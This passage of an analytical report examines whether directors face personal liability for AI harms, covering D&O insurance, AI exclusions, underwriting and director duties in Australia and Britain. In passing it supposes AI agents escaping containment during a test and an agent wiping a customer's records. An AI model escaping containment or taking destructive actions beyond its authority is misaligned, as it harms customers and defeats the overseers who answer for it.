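Directors do lose money through their own shares. If a company worth $500 billion pays a $5 billion penalty, a founder who owns a tenth of it loses about $500 million, while an outside director with $2 million of stock loses about $20,000. That loss can give a founder a much stronger reason for care than any lawsuit, but it is trivial for most of the board.

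Lawmakers could raise f, the share of a settlement that directors pay themselves. Germany, for example, makes some directors bear part of an insured loss, but Delaware has no such rule.

### How often do outside directors pay?

Meta's result was typical. In *Outside Director Liability*, Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) found 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors (those who are not also executives) of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs that nobody reimbursed. Only one, the Trans Union merger case *Van Gorkom*, followed a trial. Ten of the other 12 involved alleged failures of oversight.

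Two of those payments had recently frightened boards. Twelve directors of WorldCom, a telecoms company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, paid $24.75 million between them. Ten directors of the energy company Enron paid $13 million to settle investors' claims, plus $1.5 million in a suit over employee benefits. Nobody had evidence that these outside directors knowingly took part in fraud. The lead investors in both cases insisted that directors pay personally, and New York State's comptroller said he wanted to send "a strong message" to the directors of every public company.

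Black and colleagues thought payments from directors' own money would stay rare, because several unusual conditions have to hold at once. The company has to be insolvent, with likely damages above its insurance limit. The investors need a large or unusually strong securities claim, and the people most to blame have to be rich enough to be worth pursuing. If the company can still pay, investors who insist on the directors' own money generally recover less or wait longer.

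A later count supports the prediction. *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013) found that outside directors contributed to 13 of 660 settlements in cases filed from 2000 to 2005. They contributed to none in cases filed from 2006 to 2010, although 18% of those cases were still unresolved. Executives contributed to 2% of the settlements in the 2006 to 2010 cases. Insurers paid the whole settlement in 58% of cases and part of it in another 28%.

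The same researchers compared 65 pairs of cases in which the SEC and investors pursued the same executives over the same conduct. The SEC imposed a fine or a ban on running public companies in 60 of them. An executive also paid towards the class action settlement in only five of those 60. So the rarity of personal payments doesn't show that the executives did nothing wrong. Private suits mostly collect from insurers and companies, and a regulator can be more effective at making individuals pay.

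These figures are old, and the 2013 count leaves out derivative suits, in which a company can't pay the settlement for its directors. Large derivative settlements have also become more common. Senior and colleagues found 40 of roughly $30 million or more from 2005 to 2023, 22 of them in the last four years of that period. Larger settlements make it more likely that a company's insurance will run out, but they don't show that directors have started paying.

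### The start-up problem

Directors of a failing AI start-up face a greater risk of paying personally than Meta's directors did. Suppose a start-up and its five directors share a $10 million insurance policy, and an AI agent the company sold wipes a customer's records. The company uses $8 million of the cover to defend itself, then goes bankrupt. A bankruptcy trustee brings the company's claims against the directors, who agree to settle for $5 million. Only $2 million of cover remains, so the directors must pay the other $3 million themselves, or $600,000 each. A separate $5 million Side A policy would have covered that shortfall.

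Directors who did nothing wrong can still lose money if their company goes bankrupt with too little insurance. They may have to pay their own lawyers, and some will settle a weak claim because they can't afford to fight it to the end. Black and colleagues thought well-advised boards could avoid this by buying enough cover. But a young company with little cash is the least likely to do so, and a policy helps only if it covers claims involving AI.

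### Do testimony, reputation and reforms make up for it?

Scott+Scott, one of the firms that sued Meta's leaders, said in *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta* that the case had sent "a clear message" that powerful directors must take oversight seriously. Black and colleagues thought the real threats to outside directors who do a poor job were lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputations.

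The Meta case took up the defendants' time. Ten of the 11 gave sworn testimony before the trial, and one of them, Kenneth Chenault, agreed to do so only after the shareholders asked the court to order it. The shareholders' lawyers obtained more than 1.7 million documents.

The timing of the settlement suggests that the defendants wanted to avoid testifying in public. The law professor Eric Talley told Bloomberg Law that the timing was convenient because it spared the board members from testifying. Cases often settle as a trial opens, so the timing is not proof. But if the directors did settle to avoid testifying, insurance also weakens the deterrent effect of public testimony, because the insurers' money paid for the settlement that spared them.

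Damage to directors' reputations is harder to see. Andreessen was still on Meta's board when the trial opened, seven years after the first complaint named him. Zients became President Biden's chief of staff while the suit was pending. A less prominent director might have found it harder to get another job, and there is no way to count the people who were passed over for board seats because of a lawsuit.

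In a companion article, Black and colleagues suggested that it is justifiable for directors to face almost no personal liability. They worry, as defenders of the business judgment rule do, that fear of liability makes directors too cautious. This argument is strong from the shareholders' point of view but weaker for a dangerous AI release, where the caution that costs shareholders money may protect everyone else.

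The reforms may matter most. Meta agreed that the suit was a significant factor in its appointment of several new independent directors since 2018. The quarterly privacy summaries could also make a later suit easier to win, because they would show what the committee knew. SB 53's quarterly whistleblower reports could help in a similar way.

The reforms in a settlement can be minor. In August 2026 a Delaware judge approved a settlement in *In re The Beauty Health Company Consolidated Stockholder Litigation*, a case about the oversight of a skincare machine. The company agreed to formalise management committees that already existed and to name an employee as product quality ombudsperson. The judge called these "minor enhancements" in exchange for weak claims, and awarded the shareholders' lawyers much less than they had asked for.

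## What do insurers exclude, ask and charge for when AI is involved?

Insurers usually pay when directors settle, so they have a reason to make their clients careful with AI. They have done little so far. Few directors' policies sold in 2026 exclude AI, prices have barely changed, and insurers ask more about what a company tells investors than about whether its systems are safe.

Insurers could do much more. If the company that sells hospitals an AI assistant for suggesting drug doses applied for cover, its insurer could charge extra because nobody has tested the assistant on cases involving children, or cover claims only if someone does. It could also question the board before selling cover, send an auditor during the year, or refuse to insure the company's AI at all. Some insurers already work this way in other fields. After heavy losses to ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's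 files and demand payment, cyber insurers began to require precautions such as a second login step.

### What Berkley's exclusion would remove

In 2025 the US insurer W. R. Berkley introduced what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion, form PC 51380, for three kinds of policy, including directors' liability insurance. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the text. Berkley would pay nothing on a claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" any of four things:

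| Part | What it excludes | Suits against directors it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone's use, deployment or development of AI | Oversight claims over an unsafe release, and the suits over training data |
| 2 | The company's statements about AI | Class actions over exaggerated or incomplete claims, such as the one against Microsoft |
| 3 | Breaches of laws that regulate AI or disclosures about it | Claims that directors let the company break SB 53 |
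| 4 | Any demand, order or legal requirement to investigate, monitor or respond to AI risks | A shareholder's letter asking the board to act, or a regulator's order to investigate |

Two of the six examples in the first part come close to describing an oversight claim. One is having inadequate AI policies, procedures or training, or none. The other is breaching any duty over the use, deployment or "containment" of AI, which would cover a suit over agents that escaped from a test. Other examples are any product that incorporates AI, such as the dosing assistant, and any promise a chatbot makes, such as the refund terms that the furniture retailer's chatbot invented.

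The exclusion can apply even if the AI does not belong to the company, for example when the company fails to spot content that somebody else made with AI. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* describes how fraudsters used a deepfake of the finance chief of Arup, an engineering firm, to get $25 million transferred. The exclusion would apply if shareholders sued a board over a fraud like that.

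The second part covers statements about threats from AI as well as promotional claims about it. In August 2026 investors sued the software company Intuit, alleging that it had promoted its use of AI without disclosing how far AI was helping its competitors. The D&O Diary's *What to Watch in the World of D&O* (2026) describes this and a similar suit against ZoomInfo. Directors of a company that had never built an AI system could lose cover for a suit like these.

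The third part applies only to laws that regulate AI, which copyright law and the Illinois voiceprint law do not. The first part would still apply to Adobe's and Apple's directors, because training a model is "development".

The exclusion applies to claims against "any Insured", which includes directors, so it would remove Side A cover, which pays directors' losses when the company is not allowed to. Meta's directors settled a claim over their oversight of privacy for $190 million. Under this exclusion, directors who settled a similar claim over AI would have to pay it themselves.

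How much an AI exclusion removes from a policy depends on how it defines AI. Berkley's definition closely follows the OECD's and covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which includes spam filters. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* argues that courts would not let an insurer apply the definition so widely, because they read exclusions narrowly and reject readings that "swallow" the cover a client paid for. It adds that an insurer with a duty to defend must generally defend a whole case if any part of it might be covered.

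That last argument helps directors of listed companies less, because their policies usually reimburse legal costs instead of obliging the insurer to run the defence, and often let the insurer split the bill between covered and uncovered claims. The narrow reading is most useful when AI is a minor part of the claim. If Boeing's shareholders had mentioned scheduling software in a complaint about missing bolts, a judge would probably not let an insurer refuse the whole claim. An oversight claim about a dosing assistant clearly falls within the exclusion's wording. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over how far the new exclusions reach.

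### A different set of exclusions for injuries

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced three AI exclusions that are easy to confuse with Berkley's. They apply to general liability policies, not directors' cover. General liability policies pay when a company injures people, damages their property or, for example, defames them.

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes defamation).
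- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate policy for products and completed work.

All three are optional and apply only to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. A model that only scores loan applications would normally fall outside them. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin says she has seen more and more insurers file to use the forms, and she thinks they will adopt them soon (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are already spreading through general liability and professional policies.

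These forms can still create problems for directors. Suppose the furniture retailer's general liability policy includes CG 40 47, and a child is hurt after the chatbot tells the parents that a recalled cot is safe. The insurer refuses to pay, so the retailer compensates the family from its own funds. This larger loss gives a shareholder more reason to bring a derivative suit. The directors' own policy would cover that suit unless it also had an AI exclusion. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* calls this "gap risk", in which each of a company's policies excludes part of the loss.

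### Filed with regulators, seldom sold

Brokers say AI exclusions are rare in directors' policies, but the evidence comes from brokers and lawyers, not from a count of policies. Executives at the broker Gallagher said in spring 2026 that insurers had stopped short of broad exclusions, according to Snape's *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?*. A panel hosted by the broker Willis in July also called AI exclusions rare, according to Intelligent Insurer's *D&O market holds off on AI exclusions, but silent coverage gaps loom* (2026). They were unlikely to become widespread while the market stayed soft, with insurers having plenty of money to deploy and buyers able to bargain, according to The D&O Diary in September.

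Lawyers for insurance buyers sound more worried. Fenwick says several insurers have introduced "absolute" exclusions in directors' and employment policies. Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026) said only, in June, that some directors' insurers were "developing" them.

Insurers such as AIG and Berkley have asked state regulators to approve broad AI exclusions, but Ropes & Gray notes that several insurers have said they have no current plans to use the ones they filed. Having filed, they could still add the exclusions when a client next renews, possibly with little warning.

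Brokers and lawyers both have a commercial interest here, since brokers place the policies and lawyers handle disputes over them. But brokers see far more renewals and their accounts agree, so AI exclusions are probably rare at large listed companies. They may be more common at AI start-ups, which have little bargaining power. Fenwick also warns that some insurers narrow cover less visibly, by changing a definition instead of adding an exclusion, and brokers could miss that.

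AI cover may be worse in types of insurance other than directors' cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells AI risk data to insurers, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), she says that most companies have not bought AI policies and that many have lost AI cover.

Competition explains why directors' insurers have held back from adding AI exclusions. Heavy losses led them to raise prices steeply between 2019 and 2021. The high prices attracted new insurers, and from 2022 prices fell and terms became more generous. An insurer that adds an AI exclusion offers less than its rivals, and the client's broker can move the business to one of them. The exclusion also saves the insurer little. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date",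 according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

That could change quickly. Eileen Yuen of Gallagher expects insurers to add exclusions once losses occur, as happened with cyber risk. The follow-on suits over training data give insurers one reason to do so, because they bring copyright disputes within directors' cover. The industry calls such unplanned cover "silent AI".

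### What cover costs

Directors' cover stopped getting cheaper in 2026 but did not become expensive. Marsh's figures showed US prices rising 1% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Carrier Management (2026), and Gallagher's showed about the same for listed companies in the first quarter of 2026. Commercial insurance as a whole was still getting cheaper, with prices worldwide falling 5% in the third quarter, the ninth quarterly fall in a row (Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*).

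Forecasters disagree about where the market for directors' insurance is heading. The rating agency AM Best expects it to tighten. Hemenway (2026), in *D&O Market Expected to Tighten Under Pressure, Says AM Best*, reports that claims took 54.5% of directors' premiums in 2025, about five points more than the year before. The agency also thought that insurers had set aside too little for claims from 2023 and 2024, which were closing more slowly than claims from 2018 and 2019 had. Those earlier claims were also slow to close, and the last round of steep price rises came after them. The D&O Diary expects prices to stay close to flat. It thinks a sharp turn unlikely because most directors' insurers are still profitable and have money to deploy.

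Companies heavily exposed to AI may be paying more for directors' insurance. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's stock-market filing disclosed rising costs for this insurance, but any company pays more for it once the public can buy its shares.

Even a 25% increase in premiums would be a weak incentive. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue pays $4 million a year for directors' cover, and its insurer adds $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, because of AI. The company would not delay a release for three months of extra testing to save $1 million if the delay would cost $40 million in sales.

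Cheap cover may make directors less cautious. In Lowenstein Sandler's *New Year, New D&O Insurance Trends* (2026), the lawyer Matthew Kerman says many clients have spent some of what they saved on premiums on higher limits. Their directors are now less likely to face a claim that exceeds their insurance.

### What underwriters ask

Underwriters, who decide whom an insurer covers and at what price, have not sent boards standard questions about AI. Jennifer Sharkey of Gallagher said insurers had considered AI questionnaires, like those they once used for cyber risk and the Y2K bug, but most had decided against them. Underwriters mainly want to see that a company is "not being overly aggressive" in what it says about AI. Rik Goyton of the broker CAC Specialty likewise told Insurance Business' *D&O in the AI era* that underwriters look at what companies tell investors.

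That makes sense for the insurer, because most AI claims against directors have been about statements, and those are the claims it will probably have to pay. But it also means that a company with a poor product can satisfy its underwriter by not overstating what the product does.

Abrams (2026), in *AI, D&O Risk, and the Limits of Underwriting*, suggests questions that go further:

- How much of the company's growth depends on AI?
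- Does the board get regular updates about it?
- How do problems reach senior people?
- Who checks the models, the data and the vendors?
- Do the company's public statements match what its staff know?

These questions are close to what a Delaware judge would ask in an oversight case, so a board that could answer them well would be safer from lawsuits. Abrams is mostly describing what underwriters may come to ask. Some had apparently started by December 2026, since *Could AI lawsuits expose D&O’s pricing problem?* (Snape, 2026) reports that brokers face tougher questions about governance. Companies preparing to go public also face closer scrutiny of their AI claims, according to *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits* (Snape, 2026).

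Insurers' questions have more effect when cover depends on the answers. Ropes & Gray says that some insurers now cover clients only if they disclose how they use and govern AI, and that others cap what they will pay for AI claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan say some insurers are considering whether to tie cover and price to how well a company controls its AI. If the dosing company tells its insurer that it tests every update on cases involving children, and then skips a test, it risks losing cover when it needs to claim. That gives someone at the company a reason to check that the tests take place.

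A directors' insurer does not necessarily want slower releases. It pays when investors lose money and sue, whatever the cause. Abrams points out that for some companies the greatest AI risk may be adapting too slowly, and investors have already sued Apple over late Siri features. An underwriter considering such suits might worry more about a client that delays a model than about one that releases it with a fault few investors will notice.

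### Why directors' insurers do not monitor

For *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed 41 people in the directors' insurance business between late 2004 and early 2006, including 21 underwriters from 14 companies. The underwriters tried to charge each client according to its risk, and they cared less about formal structures, such as the make-up of the board, than about "culture" and "character". At the time, Baker and Griffith thought insurance might preserve some of the law's deterrent effect, because badly run companies would pay more.

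Baker and Griffith were less hopeful by 2010, when they published a book on the subject after more than 100 interviews. According to The D&O Diary, whose author they interviewed, they found that riskier companies paid only slightly more, and that insurance was such a small part of companies' costs that the price did not change what they did. Insurers also did almost nothing to monitor clients after selling them a policy. *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (Baker and Griffith, 2006) had already reported that insurers did not manage the cost of defending claims either.

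This is puzzling, because an insurer that prevented lawsuits would pay fewer claims. Baker and Griffith attribute it to managers, who choose the policy and do not value being supervised. If an insurer charges more to pay for inspections, managers buy from one that doesn't inspect. Shareholders might prefer the stricter insurer, but they don't choose the policy.

The interviews are more than 15 years old, and none concerned AI. But the explanation still fits the market in 2026, when insurers are competing hard and have not agreed on a questionnaire. The scholar Andrew Verstein later observed that directors' insurers still did not require precautions, unlike insurers in many other fields, according to The D&O Diary's *A Critique of Requiring Mandatory D&O Insurer Rotation* (2020). He proposed making companies change insurers periodically.

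The best evidence on the other side concerns climate change. Miazad (2024) interviewed insurance experts and found that directors' insurers had begun to monitor how clients govern climate risk. She thinks they did so because climate change, unlike ordinary bad management, threatens the insurance industry's own finances. AI might do the same. PropertyCasualty360's *AI Risks and D&O Insurance* (2026) reports that insurers see AI as a systemic risk, since similar failures at many companies could produce billions of dollars in claims.

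An insurer that fears such losses can inspect its clients or stop covering them. Inspection requires some idea of what to look for, and WTW's *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* (2025) lists the shortage of claims data as one of the main obstacles to pricing AI risk. Excluding AI requires no data, so if losses arrive before insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones, they will probably exclude both.

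### Insurers that test the AI first

A few firms sell separate AI policies, and some examine the AI system itself. Armilla, a Canadian start-up that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before covering it and can pay out if the model later performs worse. If a chatbot answered 95% of questions correctly when Armilla assessed it and later managed only 85%, the policy could cover the resulting losses. The German reinsurer Munich Re insures the accuracy guarantees that AI vendors give their customers. Its specialists study the model, and Munich Re bears the cost if the model falls short. Testudo, a newer firm, focuses on lawsuits over companies' use of generative AI.

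These insurers have more reason than a directors' insurer to care whether a system works, because they pay when it fails, not only when investors are misled. A vendor that wants the guarantee must let an outsider test its model, and a poor result means a higher price or no cover. WTW found that smaller firms were innovating faster than large insurers.

However, the coverage limits are small. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which audits AI agents against its own safety standard, advertised limits of up to $50 million when it launched in 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay authors 30 times that amount over pirated books. Ropes & Gray says insurers at Lloyd's often still decline risks from large language models because they consider them too unpredictable to price. Fenwick says the separate policies are not yet widely adopted.

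The largest developers can't buy enough cover of any kind. OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million for emerging AI risks through Aon, according to Semafor, which notes that the figure is disputed. EconoFact says some developers have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims themselves, and that Anthropic is reportedly paying part of its $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. A developer that pays for its own accidents has a stronger reason to prevent them than one with full insurance. But no insurer is testing its models to set a premium, and it can't fully pay for an accident that costs more than it owns.

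### Would an exclusion make directors more careful?

An exclusion leaves directors to pay settlements that an insurer would have paid, which should make them more careful. But it also removes most of the money that makes a suit worth bringing, so the directors may never face one.

Suppose the dosing company has $50 million of insurance and nine directors, each of whom could pay at most $2 million personally. A lawyer is considering a derivative suit against the directors that would cost $3 million to prepare. The lawyer thinks the suit has a 40% chance of settling for everything the defendants can pay, and would receive a quarter of the settlement.

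| | With insurance | With an AI exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Most the suit could collect | $50 million | $18 million |
| Lawyer's expected fee | $5 million | $1.8 million |
| Does the lawyer sue? | Yes | No |
| Directors' own payments | $0 | $0 |
| Company's expected recovery, after the lawyer's fee | $15 million | $0 |

The directors pay nothing with or without the exclusion, but the exclusion costs the company $15 million. In the formula for a director's expected cost, the exclusion raises f, the share of a settlement that directors pay themselves, but lowers both S, the amount paid, and p2, the chance that someone sues.

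If one of the nine is a founder worth $5 billion, the lawyer can again hope to collect $50 million and will sue, and the founder will pay most of it. An exclusion would therefore deter founders most, and they also have the most influence over when a model is released. An outside director with modest savings would mainly worry about a bankruptcy trustee, who may sue for smaller sums, and legal bills that the failed company could no longer pay.

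Class actions work differently, because investors can sue the company as well as its executives. If an AI exclusion applied, the company would pay the settlement itself, and the cost would fall on all its shareholders, including some of those who sued. Baker and Griffith proposed a milder arrangement, in which the law would make companies bear part of each settlement so that they had something to lose.

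An exclusion also treats careful and careless boards alike. A board that tested its dosing assistant for three months loses the same cover as one that never asked for test results. A policy that pays only if the company has done the testing would keep money available for careful companies and give boards a reason to test. But if a board fails to meet the condition, the insurer pays nothing, and the company is back in the right-hand column of the table.

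Most directors who lost cover would first ask their broker to find an insurer without the exclusion, which was not difficult in 2026. A large company could also restore the cover with its own money through a captive, an insurer that it owns. Since 2022 Delaware has let companies insure their directors this way, including for derivative settlements that the company may not reimburse directly.

If every insurer excluded AI, legislators might step in, as Delaware's did with the exculpation clause when insurance prices soared after *Van Gorkom*.

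## How do Australia, Britain, Germany and Japan hold directors to account?

Of these four countries, Australia gives company leaders the strongest legal reason to be careful with AI. A regulator there can sue them for ordinary carelessness, and a court can ban them from running companies. German law looks tougher as written, but it relies on each company's own supervisory board to enforce it. In Japan, shareholders won a $97 billion award over the Fukushima nuclear disaster, but an appeal court overturned it. Directors of a solvent British company face little legal risk from a careless AI launch unless the company is in finance.

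A director's duties depend mainly on where the company is incorporated, so these four countries' rules apply to few developers of the most powerful models, but they do apply to local banks, hospital operators and manufacturers that use AI.

### Australia: ordinary carelessness is enough

Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and senior executives to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same job at the same company. Ordinary negligence is enough to breach this duty, a much lower bar than the gross negligence Delaware requires. Judges weigh the foreseeable harm to the company against the benefits that directors could reasonably expect and the difficulty of avoiding the harm. A company's constitution can't excuse its directors from the duty.

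The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets, can take directors to court. In *It's tough being a director*, a speech he gave as ASIC's chair, Longo (2026) says Australia is one of the few countries where a public body enforces directors' duties, and that this doesn't happen in Britain or the US. ASIC doesn't need to own shares or persuade the board to sue, and it can seek a fine for a serious breach even if the company lost no money. It therefore avoids most of the obstacles that stop a Delaware suit.

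ASIC can also sue a director who carelessly let the company break the law, which lawyers call the "stepping stones" approach. If an employer's hiring software illegally rejected older applicants, a Delaware shareholder would have to show that the directors ignored the problem in bad faith. ASIC would only have to show that a reasonable director would have checked the software and that the harm to the company was foreseeable.

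Australia has a business judgment rule, but it is harder for directors to use than Delaware's. *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the chief justice of New South Wales, sets out the conditions. Directors must have decided in good faith, for a proper purpose and without a personal interest. They must also have gathered as much information as they reasonably thought appropriate, and rationally believed that the decision was best for the company. Australian courts have mostly made directors prove all this, whereas Delaware judges presume it. The Australian rule also covers only conscious decisions.

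ASIC often loses cases against company leaders. Mallesons' *Oversight* (2026), a law firm's digest of cases against directors, covers four recent judgments under section 180, in which ASIC accused 19 people and proved a breach against two. Its failed claims included those against the former chief executive of an insurance business, four leaders of the coal producer TerraCom and five directors of the software company Nuix. ASIC does win some large penalties, such as a A$1 million fine and a six-year ban for the former chief executive of the payments company iSignthis, who misled the stock market.

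State prosecutors can charge directors when someone dies at work. In 2025 a New South Wales court fined one director A$300,000 over a fatal crane incident and convicted the directors of a climbing gym after overdue maintenance led to a fatal fall. These laws protect workers and visitors, not shareholders, so they could apply to a company that used AI to steer cranes or warehouse robots. The directors in the digest's safety cases mostly ran small businesses, where one person's decision is easier to connect to an accident.

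### Who breached their duty at Star

The Star Entertainment Group owns casinos in Sydney and Queensland. In December 2022 ASIC sued 11 people, including the whole board, over the company's handling of criminal and money-laundering risks. With one recent exception, ASIC had not sued the entire board of a large listed company for more than a decade, according to Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*.

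Part of the case concerned Suncity, a "junket" business that brought high-spending gamblers to the casino and had its own room there. In May 2018 the chief executive, Matthias Bekier, received an email warning that Suncity was breaking the law in the room and exposing Star to "an unacceptable level of risk". Around the same time, the accounting firm KPMG reported that Star had no method for assessing the risks of junkets. The summary of KPMG's reports that managers gave the board left out key findings. Suncity was Star's largest junket customer, with gambling turnover of A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026).

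The rest concerned bank cards issued by China UnionPay, which did not allow customers to use them for gambling. Star let gamblers do so by disguising the payments as hotel expenses. When its bank asked whether the cards were funding gambling, Star sent misleading answers.

Federal Court judge Michael Lee ruled on ASIC's Star Entertainment case on March 5, 2026, and set the penalties in June. Hanrahan's *ASIC and The Star* (2026) counts how many of ASIC's claims succeeded. ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026) lists the penalties.

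| Defendant | Result | Fine | Ban from managing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | Breach on four of seven claims | A$700,000 | 6 years |
| Paula Martin, chief legal and risk officer | Breach on all three claims | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins, chief casino officer | Admitted breaches before trial | A$180,000 | 18 months |
| Harry Theodore, chief financial officer | Admitted a breach before trial | A$60,000 | 9 months |
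| Seven non-executive directors | No breach | None | None |

Bekier and Martin lost because they knew about serious risks and neither told the board properly nor did enough themselves. Bekier invoked the business judgment rule for some of his dealings with junkets, but he had testified that he never considered the question, so there was no decision for the rule to protect. Martin was also the company secretary, a role that reports directly to the chair, so telling only the chief executive did not meet her duty. Both have appealed.

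The non-executive directors won because directors may rely on managers without checking what they say, until they learn something that would make a careful person suspicious. ASIC failed to prove that these directors had learned enough. It accused the executives of withholding some of the same information that it blamed the non-executive directors for ignoring. Lee also thought that ASIC had overstated the threats to Star at the time, such as losing its casino licences, and that parts of the case relied on hindsight. ASIC did not appeal against this part of the ruling.

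Lee did not think the board had done its job well. He wrote that the minutes were "not a portrait of directors actively pressing management with difficult questions". In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (Lee, 2026), he added that the directors had been cleared because of how ASIC framed its case, and that this was no endorsement of how they had governed the company.

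If the ruling stands, a non-executive director who never hears about a faulty AI system will usually be as safe from liability in Australia as in Delaware. Executives, however, are at greater risk in Australia. If the head of testing at the company that sells the dosing assistant recommended a three-month delay and the chief executive left that out of the board's papers, ASIC could sue the chief executive, whereas in Delaware the company would normally have to do so itself. The risk of being sued by ASIC gives executives a personal reason to pass bad test results to the board, and directors who have seen those results have a duty to ask questions.

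The fines are probably not the main deterrent, since a listed company's chief executive can usually afford them. Bans and damage to careers are harder to recover from. Bekier testified that he had found little paid work in the four years since he resigned. He had lost an unpaid role at a Swiss AI company because an investor was concerned about the case, and recruiters had told him that he had no chance of a senior job anywhere. No one has shown that Meta's directors suffered nearly as much. Insurance may still have covered the executives' legal bills. Lee pointed out that neither executive had offered evidence of who paid, and that judges in such cases are seldom told.

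### What the judge thought of AI summaries

Star's non-executive directors argued that nobody could expect them to read their board papers in full. The papers were often very long and once arrived minutes before a meeting. Lee rejected the argument because a board can control how much it receives and when.

He then turned to AI, although the case did not depend on it and the events at Star ended in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. He accepted that many directors already use AI to prepare for meetings and saw nothing wrong with that. He was concerned about a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on AI summaries without an agreed policy. Technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment", he wrote. He advised boards to adopt formal policies and not to ignore informal use. According to *AI and board reporting*, published by the Australian Institute of Company Directors,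 few boards have adopted AI collectively, but individual directors are experimenting with it. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes the ruling as the first in Australia to discuss AI in the boardroom.

Bell thinks Australian law gives directors little protection when they rely on AI. The Corporations Act lets them delegate to a "person" and protects their reliance on advice from certain people, but a chatbot is not a person. He also doubts that the business judgment rule would protect a director who simply adopts a bot's recommendation. He suggests that boards require managers to say when they have used AI to prepare a report and how they checked it.

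Bell's most important point for AI releases is that the minimum the law expects of any director might now be argued to include a close knowledge of how the company uses AI. So far this is only an argument in a lecture, but if judges accepted it, a board that had never asked about its customer chatbot would already have fallen short of that minimum.

*AI in the boardroom* (Neely, 2026) describes an Australian case, *WLLHLL Holdings v Drebber*, in which two directors asked ChatGPT how to remove a third and took no legal advice. ChatGPT cited a clause that did not exist in the company's constitution. The judge found that the two had treated the third director oppressively as a shareholder, which is a different claim from carelessness.

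ASIC's own advice is general. Longo said that every board needs to discuss AI and decide how much risk it will accept, and that a review of financial firms had found their governance falling behind their use of AI. Holding Redlich, a law firm, concludes from the Star ruling and an ASIC letter on cybersecurity that directors should treat AI as a source of risk for the company as well as a tool for the board. Neither his remarks nor the firm's analysis sets out what a board should check before releasing an AI system.

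### Britain: a strict duty that few people enforce

British law also expects more of directors than Delaware's does. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to show the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge expected in that role, plus any extra knowledge they actually have. A machine-learning researcher on a British board is therefore held to a higher standard than a director without that expertise, which would not happen in Delaware. A British company also can't exempt its directors from liability for negligence, although it can insure them against it.

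Section 172 requires directors to do what they consider, in good faith, most likely to make the company succeed for its shareholders. They must also take into account matters such as the long-term consequences of a decision and its effects on customers, the community and the environment. Customers and community members can't sue if directors neglect their interests.

In Britain, shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf need a judge's permission. They can sue for negligence without showing bad faith, however few shares they own. In February 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity with 27 shares in Shell, asked the High Court for permission to sue the oil company's 11 directors, arguing that their climate plan was inadequate and would damage the company.

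The judge, William Trower, refused in May 2023 and again in July, after a hearing. His reasons would apply to many suits over AI safety:

- ClientEarth wanted the court to recognise specific duties on climate risk, such as giving it appropriate weight. Trower held that section 172 leaves the weighing to the directors.
- There was no generally accepted method for deciding how Shell should cut its emissions. ClientEarth would have had to show that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's plan.
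- Other shareholders did not want the suit. About 80% of the votes cast at the 2022 annual meeting had supported Shell's strategy.
- He inferred that ClientEarth's real aim was to advance its own policy agenda and not to benefit Shell's shareholders as a whole.

He also ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's costs for the hearing, and the Court of Appeal refused to take the case.

An AI safety group that bought a few shares in a British developer would face the same problems. Experts disagree about how much testing is enough, so directors with any serious safety plan could argue that a reasonable board might have chosen it. The group would have a stronger case if it could prove a specific failure, such as a release that broke the company's own testing rules and cost it a large contract. Even then, the group would risk having to pay the other side's legal costs, and any money it won would go to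 the company.

British directors face more legal risk after a company fails, because a liquidator can sue them without asking shareholders or the old board. In 2024 the liquidators of BHS, a department store chain, won about £110 million from two former directors who had kept the business trading when they should have been protecting its creditors. The Insolvency Service, a government agency, also gets roughly a thousand directors a year banned for two to 15 years. Most of them ran small companies that had failed. A start-up that collapses after an AI accident fits this pattern better than a large listed company.

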